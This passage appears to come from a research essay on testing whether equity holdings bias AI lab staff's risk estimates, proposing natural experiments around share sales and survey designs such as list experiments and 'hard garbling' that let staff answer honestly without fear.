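Asking the same people twice removes most of the disagreement between people, because each person's second answer is compared with their first. If we also assume that one person's answers a few months apart typically differ by about 1 in log-odds, about 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.5.

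A tender offer would supply the two groups. In OpenAI's December 2024 sale, staff could sell only stock units more than two years old. Researchers could have questioned people hired shortly before and shortly after the cut-off, once before the sale and once afterwards. Both groups would have seen the same news and the same new share price, but only one could sell. Researchers should compare everyone who was allowed to sell with everyone who wasn't, because more worried staff may choose to sell more. If risk estimates rose only in the group allowed to sell, the likeliest cause would be the sale. If neither group's estimates changed, that would count against Mayraz's model, in which bias fades as the stake does, but not against Akerlof and Dickens's, in which bias persists.

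Anthropic's staged lock-up will let staff sell a further 35% of their holdings early in 2027. That date is another possible test, but a worse one, because nearly everyone becomes free to sell at once and the company will have published its annual results two trading days earlier.

*Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) shows how dates fixed in advance can help estimate the effect of equity. Chief executives' equity vests in months that their companies set several years earlier, so the timing has little to do with current events. In months when the researchers expected chief executives to sell, companies released 20% more news whose timing they could choose. All of the increase was good news, and releases fell in the months before and after. This is strong evidence that equity affects what executives announce and when, but it doesn't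 show whether they believed their companies were doing better.

A repeated survey could use an existing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts about AI every month. Adding a yearly question about equity holdings would take little work, and would allow a small before-and-after comparison of members who changed jobs or sold shares. The panel probably has too few members at the leading labs to support firm conclusions.

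Researchers could also compare leavers with stayers, but they would need risk estimates from before people joined. Leavers may have been more worried all along, and they keep their vested equity, so they still have a financial stake. Joiners also differ from other people. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lab researchers mentioned that "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave academia for the labs, while academics described a sceptical culture shaped by decades of broken promises. Believers expect more powerful AI, which can raise their risk estimates and hide any fall in those estimates after they join. Researchers could account for these differences by asking people for an estimate when they receive a job offer, whether or not they accept it, and again a year after the decision and after any later departure.

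### Measuring silence

None of these surveys will work if frightened staff give safe answers. AI Impacts reduced one part of the problem by leaving risk out of its invitation, which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about it. It also checked whether the few who dropped out or skipped questions could have distorted the result, and found that the median would still have been 5% even if all of them had been the least worried respondents. But that check can't cover the 85% of people contacted in 2023 who never answered. Lab staff would also have a reason to be careful that most professors don't have.

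EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* covers two ways to hide individual answers. In a list experiment, half the staff would see three harmless statements and the other half would see the same three plus "I put the risk of extinction at 10% or more". Everyone would report only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages would give the share who agree with the sensitive one. In a randomised response survey, each person would toss a coin in private, say "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails, so a "yes" wouldn't show that the person agrees.

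In a workplace survey that uses randomised response, an employee who fears her boss can ignore the coin and say "no" every time. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that this makes the method no better in theory than asking directly. They propose "hard garbling", in which the computer changes a random subset of answers to "yes" whatever the employee entered. She can't undo the change, so she can always attribute a "yes" to the computer.

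In the group of 100, 50 people put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose the computer records a random 20% of all answers as "yes", whatever the person said. It would record about 60 "yes" answers, 20 from this rule and 40 honest ones from the other 80 people. Anyone who knows the rule can subtract the 20 from the 60 and divide by 0.8 to recover the 50. The garbling makes the estimate less precise, and each question gives only the share above one threshold, so finding the mean would take several questions.

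*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested garbling on workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. When asked directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment and 9.9% reported threatening behaviour. Garbling raised these rates by 290% and 45%, to roughly 5.9% and 14.4%. Direct questions therefore missed about three-quarters of the physical harassment, and almost a third of the threats, that workers were willing to report under garbling.

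If the most worried people in the group of 100 kept quiet at those rates, the visible mean would be between 7% and 10%, compared with a true mean of 12%. The comparison is loose, because reporting a violent supervisor is more dangerous than giving an opinion about extinction, and garment workers have much less to fall back on than AI researchers. But it does at least measure how much staff hide when asked directly if they fear the consequences of answering.

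A lab, or an outside group with a staff list, could separate silence from shift by asking a random half of the staff directly and the other half with garbling. The gap between the halves would measure silence. Any link between equity and the garbled answers, among people hired in the same year for similar work, would be evidence of a shift, since those people had little reason to hide their views. Asking about colleagues might also help. In experiments in Romania and Guatemala, described in a World Bank chapter on surveys of civil servants, asking people about their organisation instead of themselves could reduce flattering answers to very sensitive questions. An AI researcher might more readily estimate how many of her teammates put the risk above 10% than admit that she does, although she may misjudge them.

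In a later summary of the Bangladesh study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report that building rapport with workers and removing the details that identified their teams did not increase reporting. If AI researchers behave like the garment workers, AIWI's promise not to compare companies may do little to make answers to its staff questionnaire more honest.
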